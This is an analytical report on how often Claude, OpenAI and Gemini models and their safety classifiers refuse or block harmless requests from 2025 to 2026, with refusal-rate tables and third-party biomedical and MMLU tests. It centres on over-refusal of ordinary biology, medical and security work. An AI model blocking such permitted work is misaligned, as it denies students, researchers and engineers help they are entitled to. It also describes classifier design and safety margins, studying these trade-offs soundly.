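| Model | Card | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely, API |
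|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | June | 0.40% | 0.99% | 97.71% |
| Mythos Preview | June | 0.01% | not offered | 95.86% |
| Opus 4.8 | July | 0.35% | 0.55% | 97.46% |
| Mythos 5 | September | 0.03% | not offered | 97.09% |
| Fable 5 | September | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% |
| Sonnet 5 | September | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% |
| Opus 5 | September | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% |
| Fable 5.1 | September | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% |

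The 2025 and 2026 figures don't form one continuous series. Opus 4.5 handled 99.78% of harmful requests safely, a higher rate than that of any model in the table through the API. The test probably became harder, since Claude models are unlikely to have become that much less safe within months. Anthropic (2026) added more difficult safeguard tests in its February card for Opus 4.6. The apparent rise in over-refusal from Opus 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 may therefore come from a change in the prompts rather than in the models.

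Among the 2026 models, the most capable refused harmless requests least often. Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and the two Fable models refused 0.03% or less through the API, while the cheaper Sonnet models refused 0.4% or more. Opus 5 refused about a quarter as often as Opus 4.8. Sonnet's rate rose from 0.40% to 0.59% with Sonnet 5, although Sonnet 5 is more capable than its predecessor on most tests. Anthropic traces most of that increase to prompts about explosives, where Sonnet 5 was sometimes too cautious about safety procedures and regulation. On Claude.ai, it also became more cautious with child safety questions, such as requests about content moderation. Some of the people it refused in both areas were trying to prevent harm.

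OpenAI's figures don't show a steady decline in refusals either. Its December 2024 system card for o1 reported that o1 answered 93% of a set of harmless requests and the older GPT-4o answered 91%. Its April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini reported 86% for o1 and 84% for the newer o3, evidently on a harder test. These figures imply refusal rates far above Anthropic's, but the two companies used different prompts, so the gap doesn't show which company's models refuse more. Google's model cards for Gemini mostly report the change in unjustified refusals since an earlier model, without an absolute rate, so they can't be compared with either company's figures.

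### Accuracy or leniency?

A model that refuses fewer harmless requests may have become better at recognising them, or only more lenient. The last column of the table suggests that leniency explains part of the trend. Fable 5.1 refused no harmless requests through the API, but it also handled harmful ones less safely than any other model listed. The table covers seven models, counting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Across the seven, the rank correlation between safety and over-refusal is about 0.7. With so few models, the correlation could be due to chance, but it gives no evidence that the trade-off Cui and colleagues found has disappeared.

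Two of Anthropic's tests on coding agents show a trade-off between refusing malicious requests and helping with legitimate ones. Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports the opposite change. The model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

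The Claude.ai results give better evidence of a gain in accuracy. The system prompt makes every model more cautious, so both kinds of error are common enough to measure. The figures in the next table come from the September card, except for d', an estimate of the separation between harmless and harmful requests in the bell-curve model.

| Model on Claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused | Estimated d' |
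|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 99.20% | 1.54% | 4.57 |
| Opus 5 | 98.54% | 0.47% | 4.78 |
| Fable 5 | 99.54% | 0.59% | 5.12 |
| Fable 5.1 | 99.53% | 0.34% | 5.30 |

Fable 5.1 refused about 40% fewer harmless requests than Fable 5, while handling almost exactly the same share of harmful requests safely. The drop is larger than Anthropic's stated margins of error. This is close to the comparison that the accuracy version requires, in which the policy and catch rate stay fixed while the model improves. Accuracy also rises with the model's general ability, from Sonnet to Opus to Fable.

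The estimates of d' are rough because a response that avoids helping with harm isn't always a refusal, each model has its own system prompt, and the test changes. In July, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 on Claude.ai refused 0.49% of harmless requests and handled 98.51% of harmful ones safely, which gives a d' of 4.76. In September, the figures for the same model were 0.59% and 99.54%, which gives a d' of 5.12. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates to its tests. The increase of 0.36 is twice the difference in d' between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so comparisons between models are only worthwhile within a single system card.

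Even within one card, Sonnet 5 was not clearly more accurate than Sonnet 4.6, though it was more cautious about harmless requests. In June, its d' was lower through the API (4.35 against 4.65) but slightly higher on Claude.ai (4.57 against 4.45).

The API test also has little room left to show improvement. Once a model refuses 0% of the harmless prompts, any further gain in accuracy would show up only in the harmful set. The harmless prompts are also all single requests. The longer conversations in these cards feature a simulated user who tries to steer the model towards harm, so they don't measure how often a model refuses partway through a long, harmless task.

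### Training methods that reduce both errors

Over-refusal may have fallen partly because models became more capable, but developers have also changed how they teach models to refuse. Early safety training mostly showed models examples of requests to refuse and requests to answer, and left them to infer the rule. A model trained this way may learn that alarming words predict refusal, which is the mistake *XSTest* tests for.

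Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) taught the rule directly, using a method they called *Deliberative Alignment*. They gave a reasoning model a request and the relevant part of OpenAI's written safety policy, and had it reason about how the policy applied before answering. A second model, also given the policy, graded the results. The team trained the first model on the best results with the policy text removed, so that it had to learn the policy's content. They then trained it further by trial and error, with the second model's scores as the reward.

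OpenAI used this method for o1. It reported that o1 responded safely to 92% of a set of difficult harmful requests, compared with 71% for GPT-4o, and also answered slightly more harmless requests. Both kinds of error fell, which changing a threshold can't achieve. But o1 differs from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from o1's greater ability. Reasoning doesn't always help, since Opus 4.5 refused harmless requests more often when it reasoned at length before answering, which Anthropic calls extended thinking.

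A later OpenAI method changes what the model may do with a doubtful request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that refusal training suits dual-use requests badly because it forces a choice between full help and none. Their training judges the answer and leaves the user's intent aside. In simplified form, the reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety.

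A dangerous answer gets no reward in training, however useful it is, and a flat refusal gets little because it helps nobody. The highest-scoring answer to a dual-use request is usually a partial one, which might explain the general principle but leave out the operational steps. The team reported that GPT-5, trained this way, was both safer and more helpful than o3 on dual-use requests, and that its remaining unsafe answers were less serious.

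Partial answers can also make over-refusal appear to fall more than it has. Anthropic counts a harmless request as refused when the model declines to engage with it. If a model gives half an answer to a request it used to refuse, its refusal rate falls as much as if it had answered in full. Röttger and colleagues avoided this problem by counting partial refusals separately.

Partial answers can also be unsafe, because a model sometimes misjudges what is safe to say. Most of the gap in safety between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 through the API comes from requests about illegal drugs. In one case, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but then described in detail how to make the injection safer. Graders counted many such answers as failures even when the answers discouraged drug use. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in Opus 5, which sometimes gave people personal numerical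 targets in conversations about disordered eating.

Better training examples can help without any new method. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on their set of harmless requests that sound alarming, each paired with an answer that reasons about the context. The models refused far fewer harmless requests without becoming less safe overall. Similarly, in 2025 Anthropic greatly reduced the traffic its classifiers blocked, partly by lengthening the list of permitted subjects. Classifier developers can copy Zhang and colleagues' approach more directly than the other two.

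### From a model's judgement to a classifier's

A model uses all its ability when it decides whether to answer a request, and the decision takes almost no extra compute because the model has to read the request anyway. A separate classifier is usually much smaller, to keep costs down. It may therefore never benefit from the improvement between Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 if its developer keeps building it from a model the size of Haiku. A probe is a partial exception, but it can't reason about a policy.

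The model also has more ways to respond than a classifier does. It can give a partial answer or ask a question. Anthropic noted that Sonnet 5 tended to ask early in a conversation what cybersecurity work was for before starting it. The user's reply may be a lie, but it gives the model more information than the original request did. A classifier has to judge the exchange as it stands. If part of the fall in over-refusal comes from partial answers and questions, that part doesn't carry over to classifiers.

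Over-refusal also depends on how strict each system has to be. Through the API, recent Claude models give harmful answers to 2% to 5% of harmful prompts. That may be tolerable for requests about illegal drugs, but not for help with a biological weapon. On the bell-curve estimate, Fable 5.1 on Claude.ai would refuse about 1.4% of harmless requests, four times as many as it does now, if it had to handle 99.9% of harmful requests safely instead of 99.5%. The very low over-refusal rates in the system cards are for models that Anthropic can leave fairly lenient because classifiers also screen for the most dangerous subjects.

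In Anthropic's 2026 releases, models that refused fewer harmless requests did not always have classifiers with fewer false positives. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic described its over-refusal as very low, but the classifiers around it were sending nearly every biology question to a weaker model. In September, Fable 5.1 had the lowest over-refusal rate of the models compared in its card and Sonnet 5 had the highest. Yet Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked more defensive coding work than Sonnet 5's did, because it had chosen a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 in response to the model's stronger hacking abilities. Three weeks later Anthropic also chose a wider margin for Opus 5.5, a model that it said "rarely over-refused benign requests", and called the margin temporary.

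## What developers report from deployed systems, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic appears to publish more than its main rivals about how often its deployed classifiers interrupt users. It reports several large reductions, but these use different measures and baselines. Most also involved both a new policy and a new classifier.

| Date | System | Reported figure | Unit | Baseline | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
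| September 2025 | Weapons classifiers | One-tenth as many | False positives | The classifiers as first described | Anthropic did not say |
| January 2026 | Weapons classifiers, newest design | 0.05% | Queries flagged | 0.38-point rise in refusals in 2025 | Threshold, design and possibly the unit |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5, all visible classifiers | Under 5% | Sessions with a trigger | None | Broader scope, larger margin |
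| 30 June 2026 | Fable 5, cybersecurity | More, no number | Harmless coding requests flagged | Fable 5 at launch | New classifier aimed at a reported attack |
| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | About 85% fewer expected | Interventions | Fable 5 | Narrower scope, looser tuning |
| 7 August 2026 | Fable 5, biology | About 85% fewer | Fallbacks in Anthropic's tests | Fable 5 at launch | Narrower scope, retrained classifier, smaller margin |
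| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1, cybersecurity | About 60% fewer | Interventions per coding session | Fable 5's previous safeguards | Narrower scope, updated classifier |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5, biology | No number | Fallbacks | Opus 5, which had none | Broader scope |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2, cybersecurity | "High", no number | Fallback rate | None | Strong safeguards kept |

### The tenfold cut of 2025

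Anthropic began using its weapons classifiers on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, it said it had cut the classifiers' false positives by a factor of ten since it first described them, and by a factor of two since May. It gave no rates, so outsiders could not check the claim at the time.

Four months later, Cunningham and colleagues published measurements that fit both factors. Their exchange classifier refused 0.038% of queries to Opus 4, a tenth of the 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals in Anthropic's first paper. Their rebuilt version of the original design refused 0.073%, about twice as much as the exchange classifier. Anthropic has not said that its claim is based on these numbers, and the match may be a coincidence.

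If the match is real, most of the tenfold cut came before the change in design, probably from a stricter limit on false positives. The tenfold figure may also come from comparing whole conversations with single queries. The twofold cut is better evidence of a gain in accuracy, but a better base model does not explain it, because Anthropic built both classifiers from the same version of Haiku.

### How the launch of Fable 5 reset the baseline

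Before Fable 5, Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. In the model's launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain this was enough. It was concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and its models had become better at real scientific work.

One of its examples involves adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Anthropic asked several models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Its newest models did better than specialised protein models without being trained for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so Anthropic set Fable 5 to send most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. In this case, Anthropic blocked many more harmless users because the base model had improved.

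The pattern was similar in cybersecurity. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had no classifiers that blocked cybersecurity requests, so it had no false positives of this kind. Fable 5 launched four months later with the largest safety margin Anthropic had used. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the new model scored 10 to 20 points higher than Opus 4.8 and other leading models. She acknowledged some harmless requests would be blocked at first.

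The figure of under 5% of sessions covers triggers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival). Anthropic published it on launch day, before the stricter cybersecurity classifier of 30 June, and described it as early data. It also includes correct flags, so it isn't a false-positive rate.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the Fable 5 system card on another safeguard, aimed at the use of Claude to develop competing models. This safeguard was invisible to users. It made Fable 5 less effective at the task instead of switching them to another model. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

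That figure is far below 5% of sessions, but it is a share of all traffic, and the affected traffic was concentrated in certain organisations. If those organisations used the model as much as the average customer, about 30% of their traffic would be affected. At ten times the average use, it would be about 3%. Users could not see when this safeguard acted, so they could not report its mistakes, and its false positives would have been especially hard to count. Anthropic has since made the safeguard visible, and a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced language models now triggers an ordinary fallback.

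### Tighter in June, looser in July

Fable 5 was unavailable from 12 June until 1 July because of the US export controls. It returned with the new classifier, which flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. This makes later reductions in false positives harder to interpret, because some of them may partly reverse the increase.

On 24 July Anthropic released Opus 5, a cheaper model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that at launch the company expected about 85% fewer interventions than with Fable 5. This forecast appears in a discussion of cybersecurity, so it may not include biology.

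The forecast reflects a decision about how dangerous Opus 5 is. In a test on open-source software, Opus 5 found flaws in 79.4% of trials and Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with looser safeguards, found them in 80.0%. But Opus 5 was much worse at turning flaws into attacks. It reached the top score for exploits 4 times, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. In a test on the Firefox browser, it produced working exploits in 52.4% of trials, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5.

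Anthropic based the policy on that difference. Opus 5 may search source code for vulnerabilities, but its classifiers still block exploit development and penetration testing (simulated attacks on a system). Anthropic also tuned the classifiers to be less restrictive. In biology, Opus 5 has safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 and no fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could create serious risk.

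The lower intervention rate therefore does not show that classifiers improved with the models. Opus 5 came out after Fable 5, but Anthropic says it is not the more capable model overall. Sonnet 5, released in June, also received lighter safeguards than Fable 5 because it was much weaker at cyberattacks.

Opus 5 suggests another way that progress could reduce false positives. If a developer can improve useful abilities faster than dangerous ones, it can block less even with the same classifier. Opus 5 did this in finding software flaws, where it nearly matched the stronger model. Anthropic indicated in SecurityWeek that it had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks, so the model's gains in security came from general improvement. This is only one case, and the next Opus model received broader safeguards.

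### The August biology update

Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards in August. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then retrained the classifier on data based on the new rules. Anthropic's diagram of the result shows the boundary closer to dual-use research, with a smaller margin of blocked harmless requests.

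Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless from dual-use questions. It also says the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no catch rates for either version. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much of the cut came from greater accuracy and how much from a more lenient boundary.

The change in scope probably accounts for most of the drop. At launch, Anthropic chose to block almost all biology, including questions about lab results and schoolwork. Once the policy permits such questions, a classifier does not need to be especially accurate to recognise them as harmless. The update came two months after launch, and Anthropic did not mention a better base model.

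Anthropic has also described the 85% figure in two ways. In August, it described the figure as the reduction in all biology-related fallbacks across its products. In September, in *Made with Fable 5.1*, it described the figure as the reduction in triggers on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions can't both be exact unless dual-use requests made up a negligible share of the original fallbacks.

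Suppose that 10% of the biology fallbacks at launch came from dual-use research requests, and that these remain blocked. An 85% fall in all biology fallbacks would then mean that harmless ones fell by about 94%, while an 85% fall in only the harmless ones would mean that the total fell by about 77%. Press reports do not make clear which of the two fell by 85%. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes a cut in biology blocks, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* describes 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions.

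The effect across all users' sessions depends on what share of fallbacks originally concerned biology. An 85% cut in biology fallbacks would remove about 43% of all fallbacks if biology accounted for half of them, and 17% if it accounted for a fifth.

The 85% figure does not capture a second improvement, which was a better fallback model for flagged biology questions. These went to Opus 4.8 at launch but to Opus 5 by August, so a user whose harmless question was still blocked could get a better model's answer. Here, base model improvement made false positives less disruptive but no less frequent. Flagged cybersecurity requests to the Fable models still go to Opus 4.8, so security users have not had the same benefit.

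### Fable 5.1 and the wider margin

In its September announcement, Anthropic also gives its main cybersecurity figure in two forms. It first says that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than before, and later that users of Claude Code, its coding tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different quantities, because interventions include correct blocks.

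Users notice whether their work gets interrupted at all, which neither measure quite captures. If a session that used to have five interventions now has two, interventions have fallen by 60% but the session is still interrupted. If most flags occur in a few sessions on security work, the share of interrupted sessions could fall by much less than 60%.

Anthropic credits part of the reduction to a change in policy. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, as Opus 5 was. Fable 5's policy was to block searches for flaws that other widely available models could not find. Lifting that restriction reduces interventions even if the classifier makes as many mistakes as before. Anthropic does not say how much of the 60% reduction came from the policy change.

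The Fable 5.1 system card describes a more informative test, which compared how often different models' classifiers blocked purely defensive cybersecurity sessions. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out these sessions. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5's did.

The new permission to look for vulnerabilities is a less likely explanation for this reduction, because the test covers work such as fixing known flaws and responding to incidents, which Anthropic already classed as benign in July. Fable 5.1's classifiers also reached the ceiling of Anthropic's test for catching harmful requests. They blocked fewer harmless sessions with no visible loss in the catch rate, which is consistent with a gain in accuracy.

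It is the best evidence for such a gain in the 2026 sequence, but it has several weaknesses. A test at its ceiling can't distinguish a classifier that catches 99.9% of attacks from one that catches 99.99%, and that difference greatly affects the false-positive rate. The harmless sessions came from users of Opus models, who may do different work from users of Fable. The card also attributes the drop in blocked defensive work to a revised safeguards policy, and clearer rules might have made the classifier's task easier even without a better base model.

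The results for Sonnet 5 show that a trade-off remains between false positives and missed violations. Its classifiers blocked less defensive coding than Fable 5.1's, but did not catch every prohibited search for flaws in compiled software. Anthropic could tolerate these misses more easily because Sonnet 5 is much less capable of mounting an attack.

Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at cyberattacks. Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, produced working exploits in 98.0% of the Firefox trials, up from 88.4% for Mythos 5. In the test on open-source software, it reached the top score on 17 targets, up from 13.

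The card does not make clear whether the margin is wider than Fable 5's or only wider than Opus 5's. If Anthropic widened the margin relative to Fable 5 and still blocked fewer harmless users, its classifier must have improved enough to outweigh the wider margin. If the margin is only wider than Opus 5's, it may be narrower than Fable 5's, and a more lenient threshold might explain part of the reduction.

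The baseline for the 60% cut is also uncertain. The announcement compares Fable 5.1 with the "previous safeguards on Fable 5", which presumably include the classifier of 30 June. The system card says only that false positives are lower than at Fable 5's launch. If the June classifier had raised interventions by 50%, for example, a 60% cut from that level would leave them 40% below the launch level, and more than half of the cut would only have reversed the June increase.

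Fable 5.1's classifiers are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. If both percentages use the same Fable 5 baseline, for every 100 interventions with Fable 5 there would be about 40 with Fable 5.1 and 15 with Opus 5. Fable 5.1, the stronger model, would therefore interrupt users nearly three times as often as Opus 5.

There is also some evidence of how much the remaining interventions reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Both use the same underlying model, so the difference of about five points probably comes mostly from requests that the safeguards sent to Opus 4.8. The safeguards may have been right to redirect some of those requests, and some of the difference may be due to chance.

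Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep reducing interventions. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If other large customers feel the same, Anthropic may use future gains in accuracy to reduce false positives. But it chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1, so commercial pressure does not always determine its decisions.

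### Broader blocking in Opus 5.5, and Fable 5.2

Unlike Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, added classifiers that its predecessor did not have. Opus 5 had no biology fallback, but Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's because the model was more capable. Anthropic also added classifiers for the development of advanced language models.

A researcher who upgraded from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 could therefore find that ordinary virology questions now triggered a fallback to Opus 5, the model they had used before. Everyday health and school questions were still allowed, because Anthropic used the narrower rules it had written in August. The upgrade made false positives more common, but apart from the interruption, the researcher was not much worse off.

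Anthropic kept strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November. It had also expanded the programmes that give verified organisations access to the less restricted Mythos version. The expansion spares some professionals from blocks but does not make the classifier more accurate.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers Fable 5.2, tells users to expect "high fallback rates" in cybersecurity, even though the models can help with routine security tasks. It also says that, as of September, false-positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models. The page gives no figures, but this implies that the rate was higher for cybersecurity. In June, however, biology was the subject where Anthropic blocked almost everything.

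The ranking also affects what users pay. Shortly after launch, Anthropic did not charge for the input when a classifier stopped a Fable 5 request before any output. It now charges for that input in the three categories with the lowest false-positive rates, to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive. A harmless biology question is less likely to be blocked than it was in June, but the user may have to pay if it is.

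According to the same page, classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories. A user can therefore trigger a fallback with text that somebody else wrote. As people give models larger collections of documents and more tools, each request includes more text that could cause a false positive.

Anthropic says it is working on false positives for Opus 5 and 5.5 partly by using signals of how trustworthy an account is. These signals could help with requests whose wording does not reveal the user's intention. Any improvement would come from information outside the conversation rather than from a better base model. It could also help established customers more than new ones, so the average false-positive rate might fall while new users see no improvement.

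### What OpenAI and Google disclose

OpenAI uses similar methods but seems to publish less about their effect on harmless users. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it described a two-stage system. A fast classifier picks out requests related to biology, and a reasoning model then checks whether they are dangerous. This resembles Anthropic's newer design and should limit the computation spent on careful checking.

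In February 2026, OpenAI began rerouting some cybersecurity requests sent to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI acknowledged that the system might sometimes flag legitimate work, but expected the measures to affect a very small portion of traffic. It gave no number and did not define traffic, so readers can't compare this estimate with Anthropic's figures or check whether the rate later improved.

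Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI also offers unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models, but only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. It is unknown how many legitimate users are outside this group or how often they are blocked.

OpenAI has published F1 scores from tests of its open safeguard models, and its system cards report how often the guarded model answers harmless requests. It does not appear to have published a series of classifier flag rates or false-positive rates on real traffic for its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2. Flag rates alone would not show whether a change came from the classifier, the policy or the threshold.

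Kramár and colleagues at Google have published good experimental evidence about classifiers, and their findings informed the probes that Google uses on Gemini. But their test results on deliberately difficult questions do not show how often those probes interrupt ordinary users. Google also does not seem to have published a series of flag rates for its deployed classifiers up to Gemini 4.

Without figures from these companies, almost everything known about the trend in deployment comes from one developer, Anthropic. Its record mainly covers a few months in 2026, when it was adjusting the safeguards on an unusually capable model. The lack of figures is not evidence that the other companies block more or fewer harmless requests.

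### Why the percentage cuts do not make a trend

A series that starts with Fable 5 will almost certainly show improvement, because Anthropic deliberately launched that model with very strict safeguards. Starting from a different model can even reverse the trend. The next table puts the cybersecurity figures on one scale. It assumes that the reductions for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 share a baseline and that both refer to cybersecurity interventions.

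| Model | Release | Cybersecurity interventions, with Fable 5 in July set to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0, because it had no blocking classifier |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 100 |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | about 15 |
| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | about 40 |

Interventions fell by 60% from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, but rose from zero between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.1. In both comparisons, the newer model is more capable, but the policy also changed. Interventions track how dangerous Anthropic considers each model more closely than release dates.

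A large cut in false positives can also leave a high rate. If a classifier blocked every harmless biology question, an 85% cut would still leave about one in seven blocked. A classifier that started with a false-positive rate of 1% would need only a one-third cut to get below 0.7%. Readers therefore can't tell much from Anthropic's percentages about how often a biologist or a security engineer is blocked today, unless they also have absolute rates for those groups.

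The biology and cybersecurity cuts also can't be multiplied together, because each applies to a different set of requests. Their combined effect can be roughly estimated by assuming that exactly 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered a safeguard at launch and ignoring the tightening in June. If all those sessions had involved only biology, an 85% cut would lower the rate to 0.75%. If all had involved only cybersecurity, and interrupted sessions fell as much as interventions did, a 60% cut would lower it to 2%. A mixture of the two would fall somewhere between.

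It is unclear whether even that would improve on the older weapons classifiers. At a flag rate of 0.05% per query, independent flags would interrupt about 0.5% of ten-query sessions and about 2% of forty-query sessions, so the answer depends partly on session length.

It would be better to compare successive models at the same point after release. The few such comparisons available show mixed results, and policy scope changed in each case. Fable 5 launched with far broader blocking than its predecessors. Fable 5.1 launched with fewer cybersecurity false positives than Fable 5, but Opus 5.5 launched with more biology fallbacks than Opus 5.

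The rate of improvement since June is also a poor guide to future progress. Anthropic began with the easiest cases, such as questions about symptoms, school biology and secure coding. The remaining cases include drug design, virology and penetration testing, where a harmless request and a harmful one can have the same wording. A second 85% cut in biology fallbacks would require Anthropic to allow many of those requests, or to learn more about who is sending them.

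## Tests that put the same harmless questions to several models

Outsiders can't see a developer's traffic, but they can send the same harmless questions to several models and count how many each one blocks. This keeps the mix of requests fixed, which developers' own figures rarely do. In these tests, Fable 5 blocks far more of the questions than older models do, and far more than Opus 5, a later model of similar general ability. Anthropic's policy and its view of how dangerous each model is seem to explain that gap better than general ability does.

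User complaints are much weaker evidence. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a newsletter article, noted at launch that examples of triggered filters were spreading online and that the filters looked quite sensitive. But people post the blocks that surprise them and rarely mention the requests that go through, so nobody can calculate a false-positive rate from complaints. If a model's user base grows tenfold, complaints will probably rise about tenfold even if the false-positive rate stays the same. Counts of issues filed against a coding tool have the same problem, and they also include duplicates and refusals by the model itself. Complaints can still help researchers choose which questions to test.

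### The 120-question probe

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous write-up apparently from June 2026, describes a small test that used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 each received every question in a separate Claude Code session, with an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. A script counted a block whenever Claude Code returned a usage-policy error, so nobody had to judge what counted as a refusal.

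| Subject | Why the author chose it | Blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | No plausible risk | 0 of 45 |
| High-school biology | Ordinary coursework near a sensitive subject | 15 of 15 |
| College chemistry | Same | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | Same | 8 of 15 |
| Virology | A likely target of the classifiers | 11 of 15 |
| Computer security | A likely target of the classifiers | 0 of 15 |

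Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, while Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43, or 36%. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how many phases a chemical mixture can have at equilibrium. The overall rate means little, because a different choice of subjects could have produced almost any figure.

With 15 questions per subject, only the largest differences are reliable. The true block rate for high-school biology was very probably above 80%. The author emphasizes that the classifiers blocked school biology more often than virology, but a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the true rates were equal. Even with 0 blocks in 45 questions, the true rate on those subjects could be as high as about 6%. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of such questions would have a 64% chance of blocking none of the 45, and 1% is 20 times the flag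 rate Anthropic reports for its newest weapons classifiers.

The author names no institution whose reputation would support the test, but the method is simple and the write-up lists the scripts and data files. Repeating the test now would measure a different system, because Anthropic changed the biology classifier on 7 August. The result is also little evidence about accuracy, because the launch policy on biology should produce 15 blocks out of 15.

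### Thousands of medical questions

Before the August change, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. They put 6,845 questions from eight benchmarks to Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, and recorded refusals separately from wrong answers.

| Benchmark | Questions | Refused on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
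| RareBench (diagnosing rare diseases) | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA (images of diseased tissue) | 171 | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text (specialist exams) | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | 400 | 8.0% |
| VQA-RAD and SLAKE (medical scans) | 429 | 0% |

The other three models refused at most 0.4% of the questions on any text benchmark. But Opus 4.8 refused 7% of the questions in SLAKE, while Fable 5 refused none, so Fable 5, the newer model, was not stricter on every benchmark.

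Fable 5 failed to answer 258 MedQA questions correctly, mostly because it refused them. All three other models answered 215 of those correctly, so difficulty does not explain the refusals. The refusals were concentrated in basic science. Based on the published shares, Fable 5 refused about 30% of the questions from the first, preclinical stage of the licensing exam and about 3% of those from later stages. A medical student revising physiology with these questions would therefore have been refused far more often than one practising diagnosis.

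Okonkwo and colleagues could not tell whether a classifier or the model itself was responsible for the refusals. They had expected flagged questions to go to Opus 4.8, as Anthropic's launch material described, but none did. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* attributes this to the developer API, which refuses flagged questions outright unless the tester has enabled fallback. The refusals also suggest that classifiers were responsible. Of 305 refusals on the MedXpertQA text questions, 266 were empty, as if an input classifier had blocked the question, and 39 contained clinical reasoning, as if an output classifier had stopped the answer after it began. Fable 5 almost never refused harmless requests when Anthropic tested it without classifiers.

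The team asked each question only once, so the results for individual questions may differ if the test is repeated. When the team later reworded the refused RareBench cases to remove a line that described the model as a clinical support system, Fable 5 still refused 91% of them.

The bioinformatics company LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 on professional work in September, after Anthropic loosened the biology rules. The model answered only 7 of 100 tasks on one drug-development benchmark and none of the long tasks. Some of these blocks were deliberate, since the tasks included work on how viruses escape immunity. Others stopped analyses of human genetic variants, which are much less obviously dangerous. Anthropic's announced 85% cut in biology fallbacks evidently did little for people doing this kind of work.

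LatchBio also found that the surrounding software affects how often a model refuses. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a program called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Opus 5 usually refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi. A comparison between two models can therefore mislead if the testers used different software for each, or even if they used the same software and it suited one model better.

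### Scores with and without the fallback model

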